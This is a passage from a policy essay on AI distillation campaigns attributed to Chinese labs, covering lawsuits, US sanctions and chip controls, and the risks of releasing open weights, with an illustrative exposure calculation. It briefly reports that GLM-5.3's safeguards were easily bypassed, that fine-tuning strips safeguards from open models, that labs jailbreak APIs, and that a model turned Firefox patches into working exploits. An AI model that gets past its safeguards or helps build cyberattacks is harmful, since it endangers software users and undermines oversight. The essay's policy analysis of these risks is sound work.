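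Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found GLM-5.3 capable. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in a test of attacks on part of Chrome, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

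None of these tests examined where the ability came from. Z.ai says it produced GLM-5.3 by extending the post-training of GLM-5.2 with more tasks, environments and computing. In his Interconnects article, Lambert finds this convincing and argues that a company can't distil training environments or the systems needed to run them. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of training on Claude's reasoning, and says its own research shows that distillation can improve a model's cyber skills even when the collected answers contain little about cybersecurity. To settle the question, Z.ai would have to compare GLM-5.3 with a version trained without any of the answers it allegedly took.

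## What law and government can do about it

A provider that sued a company such as Z.ai would need the same missing comparison, because a court awarding damages would ask how much the student model gained from the answers. The provider would also need an applicable law. Existing law deals fairly well with lying to obtain an account, but much less well with training a model on text obtained through that account.

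### Claims a provider could bring

A provider's most obvious claim against a distiller is breach of contract, since the leading providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that buys old transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted the provider's terms. Even if the distiller did accept them, the provider would have to prove its loss. The distiller paid for the answers, so the loss would be mainly business that later went to the student model, and some of that business might have gone there anyway.

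Fraud law covers distillers' use of false names and invented companies. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that someone who lies to get a deal can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss. A distiller therefore couldn't defeat a fraud charge simply by showing that it had paid the normal price. Prosecutors would still have to show that it obtained money or property, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as property.

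The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that this law may fit better than trade-secret law, because the campaigns' operators used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that continuing to access a website after its owner has expressly withdrawn permission can violate the Act, but that breaking the terms of use alone does not. By that reasoning, a distiller who opens new accounts after a ban faces a much greater legal risk than one who keeps a valid account and breaks only the rule about training.

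A provider suing over trade secrets has to show that the information is valuable because it is secret. Providers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays, so a single answer is hardly a secret. American law also permits reverse engineering, though not obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. The provider's best precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which an appeals court accepted that a company might misappropriate a database by using software to copy a huge number of insurance quotes, even though each quote was public. A provider could argue the same about millions of answers. But a model generates its answers afresh, and a student model learns to imitate it without copying any database. Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate for trade-secret protection because providers try to keep them secret.

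Copyright is a provider's weakest claim against a distiller. American law requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. A person who edits or arranges a model's text may own that contribution, but that person is usually the customer. OpenAI's terms have given customers whatever rights the company has in the output. The provider may own the copyright in its software, but the distiller doesn't copy the software.

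A provider with a good claim could win in an American court and still collect nothing if the defendant's staff, servers and money are in China. According to Just Security, criminal indictments would be difficult to enforce for the same reason, whichever law prosecutors use. The US government has therefore looked mostly at sanctions and trade controls, which it can impose without winning a lawsuit.

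### American measures by December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | Public list of attackers; export restrictions and sanctions | Passed committee 43–0; not law by mid-November |
| 23 April | White House memorandum | Sharing information and defensive advice with AI companies | Policy, without penalties |
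| 23 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning | Sanctions and export restrictions "on the table" | A threat |
| 5 August | BLADE Act (Senate) | Public naming; export restrictions and sanctions | Introduced |
| 16 November | Commerce Department chip rule | Licences for chips that Chinese companies use remotely | In force |
| December | AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them | Cleared for the defence bill, which has not passed |

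Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, wrote the April memorandum. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that he promised the government would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them for detecting and stopping campaigns. The administration would also explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these measures makes distillation an offence. The most visible result so far is the September advisory, which lists many countermeasures.

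Rival AI companies that agree to refuse the same customers may break competition law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to create an exception for AI. Depending on its wording, such an exception could protect companies that share details of banned accounts.

The two distillation bills take a similar approach. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the bill would have the government assess foreign attacks on closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The government could then impose sanctions on the attackers or add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

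The Senate's BLADE Act has sponsors from both parties, including the Republican Bill Hagerty and the Democrat Andy Kim. Accounts differ on how much discretion it would leave, which would matter a good deal to a president in the middle of trade talks. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Hagerty's office, describes the bill as authorising export controls and financial sanctions, while Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the two departments as "tasked with imposing" them on the listed companies.

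The House bill passed committee unanimously (The Lobby, 2026). Huizenga also proposed attaching the whole bill to the annual defence bill, in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. In December, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the defence package. Eastland's report on them, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, doesn't mention either distillation bill. Both distillation bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the sponsors could probably revive the bills because both parties support them.

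### What the Entity List could do

The government can put a distiller on the Entity List under existing law. Just Security points out that the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first. If they continued distilling, the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and sanction the individuals and account resellers involved. Full financial sanctions on the laboratories would come last. The penalties would escalate gradually because a company already under the worst one would have little reason to stop.

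Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List may not achieve much alone. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled Claude in June and July 2026, and Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models. The case shows that a listed company can keep training competitive models, but it isn't a full test of Just Security's plan, because the listing wasn't a punishment for distillation and Zhipu couldn't have escaped it by stopping.

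Listed companies can also get around the restrictions. Research by the risk intelligence firm Kharon, cited by Just Security, found that Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to cover such subsidiaries automatically, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

The threat of a listing has also become somewhat weaker. A listed company would lose its chance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which the US government has allowed Chinese customers to buy case by case since January. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, and the government already bans sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

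Any listing would need a careful factual record, and the September advisory's faulty dates make it a poor basis for one against DeepSeek.

### Does distillation strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic argued in February that restricting chips also limits distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. In its view, much of Chinese laboratories' rapid progress came from American models, so that progress does not show that American restrictions on chips have failed.

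Others say that distillation helps Chinese companies get around the chip controls. FDD Action calls it a loophole that lets them draw on American models instead of training their own, and Just Security says it undercuts the controls "at the software layer". A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. If they are right, tighter chip controls would give Chinese companies more reason to distil.

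The effect of chip controls on a developer that distills depends on whether the answers it buys through an API multiply its computing power or replace some of it. Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of computing power and distillation triples the productivity of each, for the equivalent of 30. Controls that take away half its chips reduce the total to 15, the same proportional loss as without distillation. But if the answers are worth a fixed 20 units, the same controls reduce the total only from 30 to 25, or by a sixth.

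Examples bought through an API replace some of the distiller's computing, but pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning still run mostly on its own or rented chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the November rule requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence for its chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

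Each of Olmo 3's trial runs of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) took about 9,250 GPU-hours on a dataset of 20 billion tokens. At that rate, 750 chips could train a model of the same size on 100 billion tokens, Epoch's guess for MiniMax, in about two and a half days. A larger model would take longer, but a laboratory could still train it on a cluster below the threshold. By contrast, DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of training for V3, which at two dollars per GPU-hour is about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or five months on 750 chips. Chip controls can therefore slow a company in building a strong base model, but they do little to prevent it from training one on answers it has bought. Anthropic's claim that chip controls directly limit distillation is weak for this kind of training.

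Anthropic's claim about the cause of China's progress is harder to test. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Access to American chips is another possible cause. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax built their latest models with Blackwell chips. If that is true, some of the progress Anthropic credits to distillation came from chips that export controls were supposed to keep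 out of China.

Almost everyone in this debate wants to keep the chip controls. Just Security and FDD Action also want to punish distillation, so that companies can't use it to make up for a lack of chips. The evidence supports a narrower case for the controls than Anthropic makes. The controls still raise the cost of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but distillation reduces the lead they can preserve.

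### Diplomacy and retaliation

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had an opportunity to discuss distillation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship and promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. This general promise on AI falls far short of an agreement to shut down false accounts. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account did not mention AI chips, and that the White House had not yet published its own account.

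CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders' September summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a plan for talks on AI in November. The two governments could use such talks to define which kinds of distillation are unacceptable. An agreement would be easier to reach on fraudulent accounts than on distillation in general, which China defends as normal practice.

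China's threatened countermeasures couldn't do much harm to American AI laboratories, which have little business there. Just Security considers restrictions on minerals the more serious danger, because the United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths, metals with many industrial uses. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sanctions over distillation before then could put the truce at risk, which may help explain why Bessent had not acted on his warning as of November.

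### Objections to punishing distillation

China's charge of a double standard rests partly on American companies' use of Chinese models. Global Times says nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The comparison is weak where the developer's licence permits distillation, as R1's does.

The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when applied to how American laboratories got their own training data. Just Security acknowledges the objection that they trained on text scraped from the internet. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. If a company may train on an author's copyrighted book without asking, it is hard to explain why nobody may train on a model's answer that has no copyright owner. The providers'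 best reply is that distillers lied to get access and used the answers to build a direct competitor. That reply supports rules against deception better than it supports rules against learning from a model's output.

Lambert objected on different grounds in *The Distillation Panic* (May 2026), warning that broad rules would hurt open research in the United States. His concern is reasonable because American researchers rely heavily on text written by other companies' models. The danger depends on how legislators define the offence. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in May 2025 that it should find ways to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". Under such a law, a university group could face prosecution for publishing a small model trained on a few thousand of GPT's answers, and each provider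 could change what was criminal by rewriting its terms.

The two bills before Congress are narrower because they target foreign entities. Hagerty's office says the attacks it has in mind "typically" involve getting around technical controls, using fraudulent credentials and breaking the terms of use. A law that applied only when deception was involved, instead of treating deception as typical, would not affect most honest researchers. Sanctions could still affect them indirectly. If the government imposed full sanctions on Moonshot, for example, American companies that build on Kimi would need to find out whether they could legally continue.

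### Answers already collected

Enforcement can do very little about answers that a company already has. The files are easy to copy, and no known method reliably removes everything a model has learned from particular examples. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data, but they can't enforce such an order against a laboratory in China, or check that it has deleted every copy. If the laboratory has published the student model's weights, even with full cooperation it couldn't delete the copies others have downloaded.

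Just Security's conditions for lifting pressure are verifiable commitments to end the distillation campaigns and dismantle the networks of false accounts, but not the return of the data. Even these commitments would be difficult to verify. According to ASIS International, a House committee report found that people had made about 11,000 modified copies of two public collections of relay software, which redirects requests to American models.

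Sanctions could reduce the profit from a finished model by cutting its developer off from foreign customers, investors and cloud companies. They could also interrupt the supply of new answers, which matters because old ones lose value. Once an open-weight model matches the closed model that produced them, any developer can generate similar answers legally. Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average, so a year-long investigation would often end after similar answers had become legally available.

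## Whether distillation weakens or strengthens the case against open release

If open-weight models soon give everyone a legal source of similar answers, a closed developer might ask what it gains by guarding its own weights. Some people conclude from distillation that secrecy isn't worthwhile, because rivals acquire the capability through the API anyway. Others conclude that open release is more dangerous than it seemed, because developers can use every published model to train the next one. The two sides often have different decisions in mind, either a closed developer's decision whether to publish the teacher model or a distiller's decision whether to publish the student.

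### The case against open release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that he fears people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models have "no undo button" and warns that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove they are safe. The warning is correct, but a developer can't use it to determine which model would be too dangerous to publish.

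Most attackers don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can remove them and publish the altered model for ordinary users. The paper cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

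Critics suspect the closed developers' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that these companies would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture. But Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and has the opposite interest, raises the same concerns about published weights in the risk management framework it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

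Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Rather than a ban, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's. Keeping weights closed wouldn't prevent that, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

### The marginal-risk test

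Openly releasing a model that can give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already on the web. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology.

Their test has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates how much of the risk exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

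Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the existing defences were weak. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

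The finding on software flaws relied on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much weaker now that Epoch AI has used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Analysts need to repeat the test as models improve.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the open model with. A strong open model may look dangerous beside a search engine but harmless beside a closed model with the same ability. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison but warn against assuming a closed model is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that little is known about how safeguards compare, and that those on closed models might add significant protection.

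NTIA based its whole report on marginal risk. According to the report's *Background* chapter, a risk is marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and additional to the risk from weights that developers have already published.

Distillation affects the last of these conditions. Once a company has published a capable student model, another open model with the same abilities adds less risk. But under NTIA's condition, only weights that are already public count. Arguing that secrecy is pointless because a student model will appear later means comparing the release with a forecast, which may be wrong.

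NTIA also says that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of acting later. NTIA wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between closed and open models, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A weakness of this approach, which NTIA acknowledges, is that researchers mostly study models that are already out. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

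Small increases in risk can also add up, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 7% over the previous level, none looks alarming by itself, but together they nearly double the risk. Tse and colleagues therefore tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

Yet they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. A company that distils closed models may usually trail them, so it could qualify for lighter checks for every release while its models become steadily more dangerous. Z.AI would benefit from such a rule. Under the framework, developers should still suspend any release that crosses a fixed "red line", however good the closed models are by then, which limits this problem.

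### The argument that secrecy achieves little

Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* argues that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive but won't end it, so Chinese laboratories will be able to learn from every American advance. American companies are not allowed to train competing models on answers from Claude or GPT, so they learn from Chinese open-weight models instead. On this view, the restrictions put American companies that obey them at a disadvantage without keeping the capability from China. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that distillation can bring Chinese models within "a few months" of American ones, but he denies that it can make them equal.

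Keeping weights secret also hinders research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Kapoor and colleagues note that some safety research requires access to model weights, and that closed developers make experiments hard to repeat by regularly retiring old models.

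Hundreds of technology companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. The letter says that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It adds that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

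Most of these losses would come from having no good open models at all. They are much smaller when one developer withholds its newest model while others keep publishing theirs. A researcher who needs weights can study Kimi or Olmo instead, unless the question concerns abilities that only the newest model has. Analysts who judge the risks of a release by what it adds should judge its benefits the same way.

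The argument also overstates how much distillation leaks. A student model is released later than its teacher and has only some of the teacher's abilities, whereas publishing the teacher's weights would give away all of them at once. Sequoia itself doesn't call for closed developers to publish their weights.

### The argument that publication multiplies the danger

In its February disclosure, Anthropic said that the risk from distilled models "multiplies" if their developers publish them, because the capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control. An unpublished distilled model is available only to its developer and anyone the developer shares it with.

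Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier for other developers to distill than offering it through an API. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a leading model, others could distill it without restriction or continue training its weights. The release would therefore spread that model's abilities and help many followers reach the next level of capability sooner.

How much publication matters depends on the attacker. China's government can probably get access to a Chinese company's private student model even if the company never publishes it. This may be why Amodei wrote in July that open weights were "far less relevant" than the state backing he sees behind the distillation campaigns. A small criminal group can't run a large campaign and has no access to a company's private models, so publication could give it an ability it would otherwise lack.

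The computer scientist Yoav Artzi raises a financial objection in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writing that if the accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Free student models could eventually take away the revenue that funds new teacher models. That is a serious problem for the companies and for anyone who wants faster progress, but it isn't a safety argument, because less revenue would slow dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

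Supporters of open models reply that publication helps defenders. The letter's signatories say it lets a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both sides may be right about different fields. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while developing a vaccine takes much longer. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter, but those tests can show only what a model helps an attacker do, not how quickly hospitals or software companies would respond.

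Opposing distillation doesn't require opposing open models. OpenAI warns against unauthorised distillation but publishes some open-weight models and signed the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness", and its president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* quotes Scott Bessent as supporting open-source AI in the same post in which he threatened sanctions over distillation. It also reports that Moonshot denied the accusation before releasing Kimi K3.

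### The argument that providers should change how they sell access

Others think the problem is how companies sell their closed models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says that some Chinese laboratories hack or jailbreak APIs to get information the provider meant to hide. He would call this abuse and reserve the word "distillation" for the ordinary technique. He fears that broad measures could effectively ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States. He estimates that replacing them would take more than six months, and that many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other fields by then.

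The market research firm IDC (2026) points out that providers already decide who may use their models and how, and can redesign any interface that gives away unusually valuable training material. The open letter asks legislators not to confuse distillation with misappropriation, and Amodei agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response.

Better access controls would reduce how much capability leaks, but they wouldn't stop the leaks entirely. Even if the provider is to blame for selling access carelessly, the distiller still has to decide whether publishing the distilled model is safe.

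Sequoia would prefer that American providers sell the right to train on their models' answers. Verified companies from the United States and allied countries would pay for audited access to somewhat older capabilities, while the most sensitive biological and cyber skills could stay off limits. This would give American developers a legal alternative to training on the answers of Chinese models. But Sequoia would let customers publish the models they trained, so the same capabilities could still reach everyone. Leaving out cyber skills would help only partly, because permitted answers about programming can teach related skills.

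Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, suggests that allowing some distillation may be useful, because a rival that relies on a teacher model stays behind it. This benefit would matter only to someone whose main aim is to keep America ahead of China. The rival's lag offers no protection against a criminal who downloads the student model, and students can sometimes outperform their teachers.

### An exposure calculation

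A simple calculation shows how much these arguments depend on the details. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer has just finished a model with a hazardous skill and is already selling access to it. One unit of exposure is one month in which the public has the full skill without safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights now, the exposure over the next 24 months is 24 units. If the developer withholds them, a distilled student may become public after *L* months with a share *s* of the skill. The results are then:

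exposure if withheld = *s* × (24 − *L*)

exposure added by release = 24 − *s* × (24 − *L*)

| What happens if the developer withholds the weights | Exposure if withheld | Exposure added by release |
|---|---|---|
| A public student after 4 months, with 80% of the skill | 16 | 8 |
| A public student after 7 months, with 80% of the skill | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| A public student after 4 months, with 30% of the skill | 6 | 18 |
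| The student stays private | 0 | 24 |

Distillation weakens the case against publishing the teacher's weights in every row where the student becomes public. In the first row, publishing the teacher adds only 8 units instead of 24. The other 16 come from the student and can make a strong case against the distiller's decision to publish it.

Rearranging the formula shows where the added exposure comes from:

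exposure added by release = (1 − *s*) × 24 + *s* × *L*

In the first row, 4.8 units of protection come from the part of the skill that the student never learned and 3.2 from the four-month delay, so over two years incomplete transfer protects the public more than the delay does. Each extra month of delay adds 0.8 units, while each ten-percentage-point drop in the share of the skill transferred adds 2.

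If it is uncertain whether the student's developer will publish the student, the calculation should weight its 16 units by the probability of publication. At a 50% chance, the 16 units become 8 on average, and releasing the teacher adds 16.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts 80% of a skill as 80% of the danger, which is often wrong. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the student succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If a single failure ends the attempt, the student completes about 11% of its attacks. But if the attacker can easily retry failed steps, the student may be nearly as dangerous as a model that never fails.

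Another developer may also reach the same skill without distillation. If an independent open-weight model arrives after 12 months, exposure in the private-student case rises from zero to 12 months, so release adds 12 months of exposure instead of 24.

The sum includes only what the public has. In the private-student case, the distiller still has a share of the skill after four months, and so does any government or army it shares the model with. Someone worried mainly about the Chinese military would not consider that row safe.

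The comparison also leaves out the benefits of publication, which gives researchers 24 months with the weights and lets a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to another company. A developer might accept 8 units of exposure in return for these benefits but refuse 18. Kapoor and colleagues say that their own test omits such benefits, so it isn't enough to determine whether a developer should release a model.

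### How defenders use the delay

The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same for two years, although defenders can fix weaknesses during that time. Suppose the student has 80% of the skill and appears after four months, and defenders also need four months to fix some weaknesses. If the developer publishes the weights now, the public is fully exposed for four months and less exposed for the next 20. If the developer withholds the weights and gives defenders private access to the model, the defenders can finish those fixes by the time the student appears.

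| Share of weaknesses fixed after four months | Exposure if released now | Exposure if withheld | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either case | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Half in either case | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Three-quarters if released, one-quarter if withheld | 9 | 12 | −3 |

In the last row, publishing the weights is safer because open release lets many more defenders take part, while the closed developer gives access to too few partners to fix much. This is the best case for the letter's claim that openness improves security, but it depends on most of the skill leaking. If the student had only 30% of the skill, withholding would lead to 4.5 units of exposure and release would still add 4.5.

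Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. Epoch's Firefox attacks exploited the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. In biology, defenders may accomplish very little in four months. If so, withholding the weights mostly postpones the danger, except for any part of the skill that never leaks. The *International AI Safety Report* found little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of most measures to protect society against AI risks.

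A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights without ruling it out. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This staged release gave the partners some time to prepare. But Z.AI co-wrote that account, and Anthropic later found in simulated tests that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to get past.

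### The facts that decide the answer

Four facts have the most influence on whether withholding a model is worthwhile.

| Fact | When withholding protects more | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the student becomes public | It stays private | The main accused companies publish many of their models |
| How much of the hazardous skill transfers | Little transfers | Large gains on some narrow tasks, but no good measure for hazardous skills |
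| How long the lag is | It is long | About four months in general and six to seven in cybersecurity, by all routes together |
| Whether defenders use the delay | They fix weaknesses and deliver the fixes | Possible in software, much slower in biology |

The first fact could change suddenly. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they did, distilled students would more often stay private. American researchers would lose useful models, and an American developer that published its own weights would add more to public exposure than it would now.

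How much hazardous skill transfers is the most uncertain of the four, and over two years it can matter more than the lag. Until providers test models distilled from their own on dangerous tasks, nobody can say whether the row with 8 units or the one with 18 is closer to the truth.

### One developer's decision and a rule for everyone

A release that adds little risk can still be part of a dangerous pattern. Suppose three developers have equally hazardous models, and each expects the others to publish. Each can truthfully say its own release would add almost no risk. Yet if all three publish, the public faces a hazard it would have avoided had they all held back. The marginal-risk test helps predict the effect of one release, but a government choosing a rule for all developers has to compare what happens if they all publish with what happens if none do.

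A closed developer who says that a student model will appear anyway is using the same reasoning. The developer may be right, in which case its decision makes little difference. But the student would appear only because a provider sold the answers and a distiller chose to publish the model it trained on them, and rules could influence both the sale and the publication.

A rule that bound only American developers wouldn't stop most of the spread of capabilities through distillation, because the accused distillers are in China. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help much either. Amodei points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that such a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He thinks mandatory testing would work only if China took part, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because it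 also has reason to fear biological weapons.

Z.AI helped write the framework, so at least one leading Chinese developer has accepted in writing that some models are too dangerous to publish. This is a small sign that agreement is possible. But the framework is guidance that nobody enforces, and a company that followed it could lose users to competitors that did not.

In the example with 80% transfer, a rule that kept only the teacher's weights closed would prevent 8 units of exposure. A rule that also kept the student's weights closed would prevent all 24, but it would need China's agreement and would deprive researchers everywhere of both models.
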